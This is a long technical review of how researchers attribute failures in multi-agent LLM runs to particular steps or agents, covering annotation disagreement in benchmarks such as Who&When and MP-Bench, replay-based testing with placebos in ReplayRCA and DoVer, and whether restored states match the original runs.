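People labelled the runs in Who&When by reading the records, and nobody reran the agents to see whether a correction worked. Of the 184 runs, 126 come from teams of agents that an algorithm assembled for each question, and these have at most ten steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, and the longest has 130 steps. Labelling took about 27 minutes per run on average.

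The annotation guideline differs from the formula, which doesn't include seriousness. Under the guideline, experts first pick the agent that made "the most serious mistake" and then that agent's first mistake, allowing for "some subjectivity". Suppose one agent handles steps 1 to 5 of the refund run, a second handles steps 6 and 7, and *r* is 2. An expert who considers the forgotten deduction more serious than the outdated policy would name the second agent and step 6. The formula rules out step 6 because step 3 is decisive and earlier.

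If no agent made an obvious mistake, the guideline still required the experts to choose one. Every run therefore has a label, but some labels may mark a step where nothing is clearly wrong.

Zhang and colleagues had each expert label a third of the runs and mark any label they were unsure of. The three experts then discussed the uncertain labels until everyone was persuaded, rather than taking a majority vote. Finally, each expert checked another's labels. This process should catch many slips. However, the checkers could see the labels, as in the HOLogicBench review, so their consensus shows that they accepted the labels, not that they would have chosen the same ones independently.

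Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, later re-examined 29 of the Magentic-One runs and considered the labels of 14 uncertain. They found three sources of doubt, which overlap:

- In nine runs, the agents made several attempts at the task, and more than one attempt had its own plausible point of failure.
- In five runs, it was unclear which of two agents was at fault.
- In seven runs, they found no clear error at the labelled step.

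One run contains the first two problems. The agents had to find a particular entry in an online picture archive. On the first attempt, the browsing agent didn't scroll to the bottom of the page as instructed, and the label points to this step. On the second attempt, the agents tried a calendar. The coordinating agent told the browsing agent to click on a year, which the calendar didn't allow, and the browsing agent clicked on something unrelated. Two more attempts followed, and the run ended when a content filter blocked the language model. Correcting the first attempt might have made the others unnecessary, but correcting the second might also have rescued the run.

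In another run, the label points to step 24, where Ma and colleagues saw no obvious error. The agents made progress on their third attempt and had almost solved the task at step 129, when they reached the limit on the number of rounds. A higher limit might have let them finish, but the limit can't be the decisive error because it isn't an agent's mistake.

The audit is useful mainly because it gives a reason for each doubt. Another team might have found more or fewer than 14 doubtful cases, since Ma and colleagues could see the existing labels and were arguing for an alternative to such labels, in which a developer changes a step and lets the agent continue.

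Their notes also suggest why some labels were easy to accept. In five of the 15 runs whose labels they considered certain, the labelled step is where a content filter blocked the language model. Such a label identifies where the run broke, but it provides little evidence of how well experts can locate a mistake in reasoning.

### When annotators lack a convention

Some labels are inconsistent even though nobody disagrees about what happened. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026) examined TRAIL, a benchmark of 148 runs in which annotators marked 841 errors. TRAIL records a language model's request and the tool's response as separate entries.

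In one run, an agent repeatedly sent a tool malformed arguments when asking it to scroll down a page. For steps 4 and 5, the annotation places the error on the tool's entry, where the call failed, but for steps 6 and 7 it places the same kind of error on the model's entry, where the faulty request originated. Either choice is sensible, but because the benchmark uses both, a judge that always chooses the model's entry would be marked right at steps 6 and 7 and wrong at steps 4 and 5.

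The categories overlap too. In another run, the model answered without making a search it was supposed to make. The annotation lists this under both "Goal Deviation" and "Instruction Non-compliance". The two definitions describe almost the same failure, one as a planning error and the other as a reasoning error.

Madvil and colleagues work for Deepchecks, a company that sells tools for evaluating such systems, and they give examples without counting how often the problems occur. The examples are still clear enough to support a limited conclusion. An annotator could decide which entry to mark in the scrolling run by following a written convention, such as placing an error where it originates, but not by gathering more evidence about the run.

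### Does a failure have one right attribution?

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues from experts' disagreements that a failure often has several valid attributions, and that a benchmark with a single label penalises reasonable answers.

To support this, they built MP-Bench, a set of 289 runs. They recruited three specialists with between five and more than ten years of experience in AI, after interviewing candidates and reviewing test annotations. The specialists worked independently, examined every step and spent about 115 hours each. For each step they marked, they explained what was wrong and what the agent should have done.

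| Experts who marked the step | Share of all marked steps |
|---|---|
| All three | 16.2% |
| Two | 27.8% |
| One | 56.1% |

The experts rarely marked the same errors. When at least one of two experts marked a step, both marked it in only about 31% of cases on average. The shares in the table exclude steps that nobody marked, so they don't show that the experts disagreed about most of each run.

In and colleagues argue that analysts disagree because there can be several reasonable ways to do a task. In their example, one analyst expects the agents to search the web first and treats writing code as a mistake. Another considers it acceptable to start with code and places the failure later. Each verdict follows from a defensible view of how the agents should have worked. On this account, a developer should collect both views instead of asking which analyst is right.

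The argument can be set out in four steps.

1. Competent experts attribute the same failure to different steps.
2. They do so because they have different views of what the agents should have done.
3. More than one of those views is reasonable.
4. The failure therefore has no single right attribution.

The experiment doesn't establish the second step. An expert may fail to mark a step because they consider it acceptable or overlooked the error. Suppose that every marked step is a genuine error and that each of the three experts independently notices 40% of the errors. The chance that exactly one expert notices an error is 3 × 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.432, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.6³ = 0.784. Only one expert would then notice 0.432 / 0.784, or 55%, of the errors that anyone found, which is very close to the observed 56.1%. This simple model predicts fewer unanimous marks than the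 experts made (8% instead of 16.2%), as expected if some errors are easier to notice than others.

Differences of view could still be the explanation. The written reasons might help separate the two explanations, especially if each expert read the others' reasons and said whether they had missed the error or did not consider it one. In and colleagues instead used a language model to merge the reasons.

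The paper describes the marked steps as "failure-inducing", but the experts were asked only whether each action was correct, so the results don't directly measure disagreement about which wrong step caused the failure. The experts were also told to mark every recurrence of the same failure, so an expert who marked only the first occurrence would add to the apparent disagreement.

This matters because In and colleagues recommend first fixing the steps that all the experts marked. In the refund run, every expert would probably mark the malformed search at step 2, because it produced an error message. Without a copy of the current policy, few would mark step 3. The recommendation would then put the harmless error ahead of the one that changed the payment.

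### The missing-criterion reply

Even if the experts did disagree because of their views on strategy, the conclusion may not follow. In and colleagues deliberately gave them no shared view of how the agents should work, so that they could form their own. The disagreement may therefore show only that the question was incomplete, like whether the refund agent was careless at step 3. If the retailer adopts a rule about checking policies, experts who differed may agree, even though the run has not changed.

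In the example of web search and code, a developer could accept either order or require the agents to consult a source before calculating anything. The code step is an error only under the second rule. The developer may have no deep reason for choosing one rule, but once the choice is public, annotators no longer need to supply their own.

If this reply were complete, people who shared a criterion would mostly agree. Zhang, Feng and colleagues provide the best available test of this. They gave 22 graduate students in computer science a common definition of the root step and used 100 runs for practice. The students read the runs independently. In the main stage, 294 runs had more than one annotation, which gave 310 pairs to compare.

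| Comparison between two annotators | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same responsible role | 66.1% |
| Exactly the same step | 40.3% |
| Steps no more than five apart | 50.3% |
| Steps more than 20 apart | 38.1% |

In runs of this length, two people choosing steps at random would hardly ever agree, so 40.3% agreement reflects a good deal of shared judgement, though it is far from consensus. Over a third of the annotators' answers were more than 20 steps apart, which suggests that the annotators often chose different mistakes. If they had mostly disagreed about exactly where one mistake began, their answers would have been close together.

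So the shared definition didn't remove most disagreement about the step, which counts against the simplest form of the reply. The remaining disagreement may still have been resolvable. A student who missed an early error would have named a later one, even while applying the definition correctly. Two people could also interpret the definition differently when deciding whether an unrepaired error was decisive.

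The review that followed weakly supports a more optimistic view. Two experts checked the disagreements against the tasks, records and written reasons. After a final check of all 1,200 runs, the team excluded 60 because of unresolved ambiguity, invalid labels or inadequate support, and considered the remaining 95% to have defensible labels. But they don't report whether another pair of experts would have chosen the same labels.

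The MP-Bench and LongRCA Bench figures can't be compared directly because the runs were different, and the MP-Bench experts marked every incorrect action while the LongRCA annotators chose one root step. A fairer test would randomly assign annotators to judge the same runs with or without a written criterion. If the criterion raised agreement sharply, that would strongly support the reply. If annotators still disagreed after reading one another's reasons and confirming that they had missed nothing, the case for several valid attributions would be much stronger.

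### An objective answer need not be a single step

The refund run with *r* = 2 shows that In and colleagues can be right about single labels even if they are wrong about perspectives. Everyone can agree on the policy, the rate, the deduction and what each correction would produce, yet no single correction repairs the run. A judge who insists on one step has to add a convention, such as choosing the earliest mistake.

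A failed run can also have more than one decisive step in the ordinary sense, since Ma and colleagues report that several different interventions can each rescue the same run. Choosing the earliest of these steps is again a convention. An annotator who names a later decisive step hasn't made a factual mistake, but a benchmark that accepts only the earliest would mark the answer wrong.

Both cases have an objective answer to the fuller question of what would happen under each correction or combination of corrections. For *r* = 2, a judge giving a complete verdict would report that steps 3 and 6 are both wrong, and that correcting only the rate gives $12, correcting only the deduction gives $6, and correcting both gives the required $10. Anyone can check these figures, and none of them depends on which mistake a judge considers more serious.

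A benchmark can still use single-step labels, because they are easy to score. To be interpretable, these labels need a definition that specifies which failure is meant, whether later mistakes remain after a correction, and how to choose among several qualifying steps. Annotators should also be able to answer "no single step". Otherwise, an annotator who correctly understands the *r* = 2 run has to give a label that omits half of what went wrong.

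## Testing a claimed cause by replaying the run

In a replay, a developer restores the state before a step, changes something, and lets the agent continue, so she can observe how the rest of the run goes instead of imagining it. To test whether the outdated policy at step 3 caused the wrong refund, she would restore the server and the agent's record to their state before step 3, substitute the current policy, and see how much the agent refunds.

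The formal definitions of a cause had to stipulate whether the agent repeats its later mistakes, whereas a replay shows whether it does. Because the agent's choices are partly random, the result is a success rate instead of a yes or no. Suppose *r* is 2 and the agent, once it has the right rate, remembers the deduction in 3 of 10 continuations. It pays the correct $10 in those three and $12 in the other seven, so correcting step 3 leads to the correct payment 30% of the time.

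Replaying a run can be worth the effort because a step's effect is often hard to judge from its content. In *Bridge Evidence*, Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) deleted single documents from what a search agent had read and reran the rest of each search. Across 23,322 documents, the harm from a deletion was almost unrelated to how much the document helped a model answer the question when the model read only that document (a rank correlation of −0.026). For example, one question was about the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. The agent needed a passage that gave only her name before it could search for her party, although the passage looked useless by itself. Some of the measured effects may be chance variation, because each altered rerun was compared with the original search and not with an unaltered rerun.

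### ReplayRCA and the placebo

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses replay to score models that diagnose failures. Because an agent that failed once may succeed on a second try without help, the paper compares every correction with a placebo. Its test environment, OpsWorld, simulates the back office of an online retailer, and one family of tasks closely resembles the refund example. In these tasks, the agent must find the current compensation policy when an outdated one is also present, apply the right percentage and deduct earlier refunds. The outcome check requires refunds to be correct to the cent.

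A diagnosing model receives the full record of a failed run and learns that it failed, but not why. The scoring has five steps.

1. The model names one step and one replacement action.
2. A program restores the environment to its state just before that step. It re-executes every earlier action and confirms that each result matches the record exactly.
3. The program executes the replacement action, and the same agent continues on its own. It does this five times.
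4. For the placebo, the program restores the same state, executes the agent's original action, and lets the agent continue another five times.
5. The score, called causal repair, is the difference between the two success rates.

In symbols, let *a*ₜ be the original action at step *t* and *a*′ the replacement. *Y*ⱼ is 1 if continuation *j* succeeds and 0 if it fails. With *k* = 5 continuations of each kind,

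causal repair = (1/*k*) Σ *Y*ⱼ(*t*, *a*′) − (1/*k*) Σ *Y*ⱼ(*t*, *a*ₜ).

The diagnosing model can't slip the agent any advice, because the program discards or shortens free text in the replacement action.

In one 44-step run, an agent handled a claim for late deliveries and failed the outcome check only on its email to the customer at step 43. The 13 diagnosing models proposed the following corrections.

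| Diagnosing models | Step | Replacement action | Successes with replacement | Successes with placebo | Causal repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 and six others | 43 | Send a different email | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-6 Luna | 43 | Send a different email | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +60 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 34 | Look up a particular order | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
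| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 34 | Look up another order | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +20 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 42 | Refund €12.26 instead of €2.66 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the calculation is 4/5 − 1/5 = 3/5, or +60 percentage points. Gemini 3.8 Flash got a negative score because it replaced a refund that was evidently correct.

The placebo has to repeat the action at the step being corrected. When it repeated the refund at step 42, the agent succeeded three times out of five, presumably because it was still free to write a new email afterwards. When the placebo repeated step 43, which sent the inadequate email again, the agent succeeded only once.

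With only five continuations in each group, a score of +60 is weak evidence about a single run. If a correction has no effect and five of the ten continuations happen to succeed, the corrected group will still contain four or five of those successes about 10% of the time (26 of the 252 possible divisions). An average over many runs is more informative.

Canale and Soulis selected agent failures so that lucky recoveries would be rare. The agent had to fail at least two of three attempts at the task and succeed in at most one of five replays from its first irreversible action, such as a refund. Of the 78 failures that met the first condition, 62 also met the second.

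Grok 4.7 had the highest average score on these 62 failures, +51.3 points (95% interval 40 to 63), and Claude Haiku 5.5 had the lowest, +32.3. None of the 78 pairwise differences between models remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons, so the order isn't a reliable ranking. The Claude models ran below their highest reasoning setting, and Haiku's score rose to +47.4 when Canale and Soulis ran it at the highest setting.

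There is firmer evidence that current models can often find a single action that rescues a failed run. As a baseline, Canale and Soulis picked a step at random and repeated the agent's own action there. The agent succeeded in 27.7% of these continuations without any diagnosis. After subtracting the placebo, the baseline scored about zero (−0.6).

They also ranked the models by how often each agreed with a label, which for each failure was the step that the other models chose most often. GPT-6 Astra agreed with this label most often, on 87% of the failures, but ranked eighth on causal repair. Some of the mismatch is probably noise, because the causal-repair ranking has a split-half reliability of 0.47, where 1 would mean that two halves of the data rank the models identically. But the two scores also measure different things, since a model can agree with the others about where a run went wrong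 and still propose an action that doesn't help.

### Always naming the last step

Some benchmarks place so many labels at the end of the run that a judge can score well without reading anything. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found that always naming the last step is correct 67–96% of the time on three sets of failed runs from a collection they had built on τ-bench. Canale and Soulis state this finding more broadly, as applying to existing benchmarks, but the same rule is right only 12% of the time on the Magentic-One runs in Who&When.

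The high figures come from a labelling convention. Most failures in the collection are omissions, in which the agent stops or hands the customer over to a person when it could still have completed the task. No step in these runs made success impossible, so Naagarajan and Streif labelled the step where the agent gave up, which is usually at the end of the run. When they explained this convention to a judge model, its accuracy rose to 85% on one of the three sets, still slightly below the 88% achieved by always naming the last step.

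They then looked for failures in which replay could confirm the decisive step. In this kind of replay, a program goes through the agent's changes to the database, without involving an agent, and finds the earliest one after which the known correct actions can no longer produce the required result. Only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%) contained such a change. In those failures, the labels were closer to the middle of the run, and rules that used only a step's position did little better than random guessing.

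Even a step confirmed in this way may not be a reasoning error. If the retailer can't reverse a payment, the program would pick step 7 of the refund run, even though the agent's reasoning went wrong at steps 3 and 6.

Naagarajan and Streif recommend subtracting from a method's score the accuracy of the best rule that picks a step by position alone. Of the 30 comparisons they made this way, six showed a reliable advantage over the rule, all on mathematical solutions in ProcessBench. Published methods can still beat a simple position rule on agents' runs. On the automatically assembled part of Who&When, their accuracy ranges from 12.5% to 51.6%, compared with 15.9% for always naming the first step.

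Causal repair gives much less reward for guessing the end of the run. When Canale and Soulis forced GPT-6.1 Sol to act at the last step but let it choose the action, its score fell by 17.1 points (95% interval 6 to 28), from +45.2 to +28.1. The score stayed well above zero because some runs lack only a final action. When models chose the last step themselves, the agent then succeeded 90% of the time.

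### Planting an error in a successful run

Researchers can also replay the opening of a successful run exactly and then insert an error. *Who&When Pro* (2026) used this method to produce 12,326 failed runs from 26 benchmarks. According to *ReCast* (2026), *Who&When Pro* keeps a run only if the error turns success into failure, and labels it with the responsible agent, the step and one of 18 kinds of error. The earlier *AgenTracer* also used replay and planted errors to label failed runs.

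A researcher who plants an error in a run knows what the error is and where it occurs, so the label doesn't depend on an annotator's reading. She is less certain that the error caused the failure if she continues each version of the run only once. Suppose an agent would fail 30% of the time from a given point even without a planted error, and she plants 100 errors, half of them harmless and half always fatal. If she labels an error as the cause whenever the run fails, she will label the 50 fatal errors and about 15 harmless ones as causes, so nearly a quarter of those labels will be wrong. Continuing the run repeatedly with and without each error would expose most of the wrong labels.

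Requiring the run to fail also excludes every error from which the agent recovers. *When Failures Propagate* (2026) excludes these errors too, in a study of agents that retrieve documents, because a recovered run has no failure to attribute. This is sensible for testing attribution, but the remaining runs can't be used to estimate how often a given kind of mistake makes a run fail. In the refund example, a builder who removed the deduction from a correct run would discard the altered run when *r* is 0 and keep it otherwise.

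A planted failure usually has one cause, but natural failures often have several. *ToolRobustBench* (2026) reports a check of whether correcting the main error would repair the result in 98 failures by agents that call tools. The correction would work in all 48 cases with a single error, in 82.1% of those where one error had led to others, and in none where several independent errors occurred together. The 100% and 0% results follow almost automatically from how the benchmark sorts its failures. A method that does well on single planted errors could still do badly on the refund run with *r* = 2, where two independent mistakes each make the payment wrong.

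The planted error may also be unlike the agent's own mistakes. If an agent opens an outdated policy unprompted, something about the task or the agent probably led it there and may do so again. An error that somebody else inserts has no such cause. Where the error appears in the record also matters. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) describes an experiment by Chen and colleagues that presented identical wrong claims either as a model's own reasoning or as coming from elsewhere, such as a user or a tool. Models explicitly corrected the claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often when the claims seemed to come from elsewhere.

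Natural failures, such as those that Zhang, Feng and colleagues collected, avoid these problems but bring back the uncertain labels.

Even when an error is planted, its location can be open to disagreement. In a test described in *VERSE* (2026), a model reviewed 1,354 runs, each with one planted fault. The model included the right class of fault among its candidates 98.7% of the time and ranked it first 62.0% of the time, but named the exact step in only 36.9% of runs. Part of that shortfall comes from the scoring convention. In all 169 runs where the fault made the agent finish too early, the model named the message just after the planted point, which counted as wrong. Either position is a reasonable answer when the error is that something is missing.

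### DoVer: editing a plan and trying again

Ma and colleagues, who had found many of the Who&When labels doubtful, built DoVer to test diagnoses by acting on them. DoVer splits a failed run into separate attempts, each beginning with a new plan. For each attempt, a language model proposes what went wrong and rewrites either the plan or an instruction from the coordinating agent. DoVer then restores a checkpoint, makes the edit and lets the agents continue. It does this three times.

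A diagnosis counts as validated if at least two of the three reruns succeed. It counts as refuted if fewer than two succeed and the agents carried out the edit but made little or no progress in at least two reruns. The table omits a small group of partly validated diagnoses.

| Tasks | Edited attempts | Successful reruns | Validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench tasks in Who&When | 72 | 17.6% | 15.3% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
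| GAIA tasks in Who&When | 99 | 17.6% | 16.2% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| Other GAIA tasks, from the easiest level | 63 | 27.5% | 34.9% | 23.8% | 28.6% |
| GSMPlus mathematics problems | 198 | 49.0% | – | – | – |

A diagnosis often remains inconclusive because the agents fail to carry out the edit. In one case, the edit required the browsing agent to jump to the bottom of a page, but the agent had no tool for doing so. After Ma and colleagues added one and improved the handling of PDF files, DoVer could solve three cases that had been inconclusive. GPT-5 assessed whether the agents had followed each edit and how much progress they had made, so the verdicts still depend partly on a model's judgment.

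The results would be more informative with a placebo that restored the checkpoint and changed nothing. Ma and colleagues instead compared DoVer with two methods that critique a run's final answer, neither of which rescued any of the 26 failed GAIA cases from Who&When. That comparison doesn't show how often the agents would have succeeded if rerun without an edit, and the rate varies too much between settings to guess. Reruns from random steps succeeded 27.7% of the time in OpsWorld, while Canale and Soulis cite 6.9% for unguided reruns in another collection of failures. If the rate for DoVer's agents were 6.9%, the edits would account for most of the 17.6% success rate, but if it were 27.7%, the edits would have lowered it.

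"Refuted" is also too strong for some failed repairs. With *r* = 2, an edit that corrected only the refund agent's rate would fail whenever the agent still forgot the deduction, even though the diagnosis had identified a real mistake.

### Is the restored state the right one?

A replay is informative only if the restored state behaves like the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that researchers should measure whether it does and report the result. They point out that a complete state includes more than files and databases. For example, computers usually draw "random" numbers from a fixed sequence, so a restored program must resume at the same place in the sequence to get the same numbers.

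Pakhomov and Nijkamp demonstrated the problem with 24 states from AgentCE-Bench, an agent benchmark whose tools can fail at random. They replaced the agent with a fixed script so that no language model could introduce variation. For each state, they restored five copies from identical snapshots. The copies always agreed with one another, but they diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots hadn't recorded the position in the random sequence. Once they restored that as well, every state matched the original run.

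Agreement among the copies was misleading, as agreement among judges can be, because the copies all shared one mistake. Only comparing them with the original run, or with a separate re-execution of its earlier steps, revealed the mistake. The final grade never changed, so the consequences may be small in practice. Pakhomov and Nijkamp didn't measure whether such differences affect an agent that a language model controls.

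How exact a replay must be depends on the claim. To claim that a particular run would have ended differently, a researcher needs an exact replay with the same random numbers. ReplayRCA compares success rates, so the restored state only needs to give the agent the same chances as the original. OpsWorld makes restoration easier because its tools always return the same result from the same state. The placebo also goes through the same restoration as the correction. Pakhomov and Nijkamp list DoVer and Who&When Pro among the projects that continue runs from restored or rebuilt states without reporting how closely these match the originals.

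In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) measured how often replays matched the original runs in AppWorld, a simulated environment of apps and their databases. They re-executed the recorded code from all 71 failed runs in an older collection, again without a model. They replayed each run twice in each of two settings, for a total of 284 replays. The table shows how many of the 71 runs matched the original under each check.

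| What had to match | Declared settings | Random generator reset before each interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Printed output, database changes and verdict | 42 | 68 |
| Database changes and verdict | 66 | 70 |
| Verdict only | 70 | 70 |

The gap between the settings shrinks from 26 runs to 4 when the printed output no longer has to match. Most of the mismatched output was text about when a login token expires, which had no effect on the final database. Liu and Lu warn against ignoring such text, since a live agent would read it and might react.

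Two replays can also pass every check but differ in state that the checks miss. For one run, the two settings produced the same output, database contents and verdict. Liu and Lu then sent the same password-reset request from both end states. The responses matched, but the databases no longer did, because the random generators had been at different positions. Aligning the generators removed the difference.

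Dropping the runs that don't replay exactly can distort a sample. Under the declared settings, only 4 of the 24 runs with at least 20 interactions passed the full check, compared with 38 of the 47 shorter ones. Keeping only the exact matches would therefore have removed most of the long runs. Length may not be the reason they failed, since the runs that failed the check also tended to include repeated logins.

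### What a successful repair establishes

If the replay is faithful and a correction does much better than its placebo, that is objective evidence that changing the action would have helped that agent, because anyone with the same environment can repeat the test. It doesn't show that the reasoning behind the original action was false.

Some of ReplayRCA's results show how a model can recommend a good correction without knowing what the agent got wrong. In 33 of the 62 failures, part of the information was in images, such as photographed forms. Two of the diagnosing models can't read images, yet they scored +42.4 and +39.4 on these failures, against an average of +39.3 for all the models. Often a good correction was to make the agent open an image, which a model can recommend without knowing what the image contains.

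Correcting a real mistake can even lower the success rate. With *r* = 4, the refund agent's two errors cancel and it pays the correct $8. If a developer restores the state before step 3 and supplies the current policy, an agent that still forgets the deduction will pay $12. If that happened in every continuation, while the placebo always led to $8, the correction would score −100 points. A developer has to compare step 3 with the current policy to learn whether it is wrong, and replay the run to learn what correcting it would do.

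A successful repair doesn't identify the earliest cause either. Canale and Soulis acknowledge this with the example of an agent that skips the policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Correcting either step can fix the outcome, and their score counts both corrections. In the refund run, the most reliable correction is to pay the right amount at step 7, which would help one customer but leave the outdated policy on the server for the next run.

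Failed repairs are harder to interpret. Five of the 62 runs still failed with every model's correction. These runs may contain several independent mistakes, which a single action can't fix, or there may be a right action that none of the 13 models found.

The results also depend on the agent. Canale and Soulis mostly studied small models, and one of them produced 41 of the 62 failures. They also tried to collect failures from a stronger agent, but 210 attempts yielded only three failures that it repeated on a second or third try. Even for those three, the agent succeeded in at least three of five placebo replays. As agents improve, researchers may need many more attempts to find failures stable enough to test.

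Every continuation needs an outcome check, and any fault in the check carries over to the replay. If the check wrongly rejects a rounded average, removing the rounding will look like the most successful repair, even though the agent made no mistake. Many tasks also take place in environments that nobody can fully restore. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) identifies hidden state, irreversible operations and changing external services as the main obstacles. For example, a retailer can rerun a refund in a copy of its database, but a real customer will already have read the agent's first message.

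## Why subtle errors are harder to attribute than overt ones

A developer has to suspect a particular step before she can replay a run. In the refund run, the error message at step 2 gives her somewhere to start, but the errors at steps 3 and 6 look like ordinary work. Subtle errors therefore seem harder to attribute than overt ones, though this is difficult to test. They tend to occur in long, specialised tasks that would be hard to diagnose anyway, and any test first needs a way to measure subtlety.

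### Three measures of subtlety

The most direct measure of an error's subtlety is its miss rate, the share of independent readers who look for the error and don't find it. To calculate it, researchers have to know about the error from another source, for example because they planted it. If they count only errors that at least one reader found, they will leave out many of the subtlest. Suppose a dataset contains 100 errors with a miss rate of 0.2 and 100 with a miss rate of 0.8, and three people read each run. All three will miss an easier error 0.8% of the time (0.2³) and a harder one 51% of the time (0.8³), so the labels will cover about 99 of the easier errors and 49 of the harder ones.

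Delay, the number of steps between an error and its first visible symptom, depends partly on how the record is divided into steps. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) points out that merging a correct operation with a faulty one makes the location of the first error less precise, and merging steps also shortens the delay.

Checking effort is the recomputation or outside knowledge a reader needs to expose the error. It includes the time the easiest adequate check takes and the sources it requires from outside the run. A reader can check step 6 in a few seconds using only the record. They can check step 3 just as quickly, but only if they have the current policy.

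Two invented examples show that these measures can give different results. In the first, an agent knows that every delayed order went through the Leeds depot. It sees that a customer's order went through Leeds and concludes that the order was delayed. This is a logical mistake, because punctual orders may go through Leeds too. Many readers would probably accept the inference, although they need only the two premises to check it. The symptom can also appear at the next step, if the agent looks up the delivery date and finds that the order arrived on time.

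In the second example, an agent arranging a visit to Australia's parliament writes that Sydney is the capital and books a hotel there. Most readers will notice this factual mistake immediately, but they need to know from outside the run that the capital is Canberra. The agent may take forty more steps before it asks for a taxi to Parliament House and learns that the journey is almost 300 km.

| Error | Miss rate | Delay | What exposes it |
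|---|---|---|---|
| Every delayed order went through Leeds, so this order was delayed | Probably high | 1 step | The two premises |
| Sydney is the capital of Australia | Probably low | 40 steps | General knowledge |
| Step 6 of the refund run | Probably moderate | No symptom in the run | The figure from step 5 and a new calculation |
| Step 3 of the refund run | Close to 1 for readers without the current policy | No symptom in the run | The current policy |

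The miss rate is closest to what people usually mean by "subtle", but using it makes the claim that subtle errors are harder to attribute nearly circular. If an error counts as subtle because readers fail to find it, readers asked to find it will often fail. Delay and checking effort allow a fairer test because researchers can determine both without relying on whether readers found the error.

### No sign in the record

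When a program crashes, it usually prints a list of the operations in progress, which narrows the search for the fault. *From Guessing to Seeing* (2026), a study of automated program repair, contrasts this with a test that reported only that it expected 10 and got 0. A language model that had only the code and this message attributed the failure to a subtraction inside a loop. Another agent then added code to log the program's values as it ran, which revealed that the loop had ended before the program reached the subtraction.

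Written reasoning can give even less evidence of where an error occurred. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that only 32.9% of one model's failed solutions contained a false equation that a checker could locate. The rest may have failed in other ways. For example, a model that misreads the question can still write only true equations.

Naagarajan and Streif provide some evidence that failed runs are harder to detect without visible signs of error. Their monitor measures how far an agent's internal activations, the numbers its language model computes while working, differ from those in successful runs. They report AUROC, the probability that the monitor scores a randomly chosen failed run as more suspicious than a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.5 is chance. The monitor scored 0.787 on 660 τ-bench runs, but only 0.624 (95% interval 0.52 to 0.72) on 73 failures and 62 successes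 without tool errors. The smaller set combines runs from two collections, so the missing error messages may not explain the whole drop. The monitor was also tested on recognising failed runs, which is easier than finding the responsible step.

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *REFLECT*, address how to locate errors in "silent failures", which are runs that fail without raising an error. The term describes the run rather than the faulty step, so a silent failure may still contain an obvious contradiction. Their method proposes a faulty step, replays the run with a patch designed for that diagnosis, and checks whether the outcome changes. If the change is successful, the method uses it as evidence to refine the original attribution.

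Lin and colleagues tested the method on four multi-step reasoning benchmarks. On all four, it located errors more accurately than other methods that used the same auditing model, with the largest gains on structured records of tool use. This supports the idea that replay can supply evidence missing from the record of a silent failure. But the tests compared methods rather than types of failure, so they don't establish how much harder silent failures are to attribute than overt ones.

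A judge may notice an error that has no overt sign and still blame a different step. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) measures missed errors and wrong choices separately, using 869 human-labeled runs and a system that flags possible errors, filters them, and then chooses the critical one. Where the system gave the wrong answer, it had never flagged the critical error in 42.1% of cases and had flagged it but filtered it out in 17.7%. In the remaining 40.2%, the critical error reached the last stage, but the system chose a different one. Better detection of subtle errors would therefore help, but much of the attribution problem would remain.

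### Delay and inherited errors

*Error Trace Regression* describes a subtle planning error at step 3 that corrupts an agent's memory and tool calls for fifty steps before anything visibly fails. A judge working back from the failure then has about fifty steps to search. *SAFARI* adds that reading a very long run in one go causes "attention dilution" in a model, and that some runs don't fit into a model's input at all. Both difficulties are plausible, but neither paper separates the effect of delay from that of length.

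During the delay, the agent may take further steps that follow correctly from its mistake. These steps inherit the error but look sound to a reader who compares each step only with the one before. A reader who then learns that the payment in the refund run was wrong can most easily blame the payment step, because the wrong amount is visible there.

*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents a five-stage method for separating the step that introduces an error from the steps that carry it forward.

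1. Find the step where the failure becomes visible, which is usually the final answer.
2. Divide the run into subtasks, and link each step that produces information to the steps that use it.
3. Follow these links backwards from the visible failure. Then read the linked steps in order and mark where an error enters, passes on, changes or gets corrected. Separately, look for loops in which the agents repeat themselves without making progress.
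4. Select up to two candidate errors from the links and up to two from the loops.
5. For each candidate, judge whether a minimal repair would have prevented the failure, then name one step.

Language models do most of this work, including judging repairs, and nobody replays the run. A later wrong step counts as a carrier unless it adds a new error, substantially changes the old one or makes an important decision about how to proceed. In the refund run with *r* = 1, step 2 is a recovered deviation and step 3 is a source. Step 6 carries the wrong rate and adds a new error, and the failure becomes visible at step 7.

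On Who&When, the method improved on the best previous step accuracy by 3.45 percentage points for the Magentic-One runs and 4.40 points for the automatically assembled teams. These gains are small. With 58 Magentic-One runs, 3.45 points is two more correct answers, and the benchmark's labels are often doubtful. The method also needs to identify the source, which it can't do at step 3 without the current policy.

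Other researchers have looked for the source of an error in the internal states of a language model that reads the run. *ReCast* tested whether such states, or numerical representations of the text, separate root-cause steps from all others. It measured separation with the silhouette index, which compares each step's distance from steps of its own kind with its distance from steps of the other kind. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0 means essentially none. The best result without special training was 0.17 on the Magentic-One runs and 0.03 on the automatically assembled ones.

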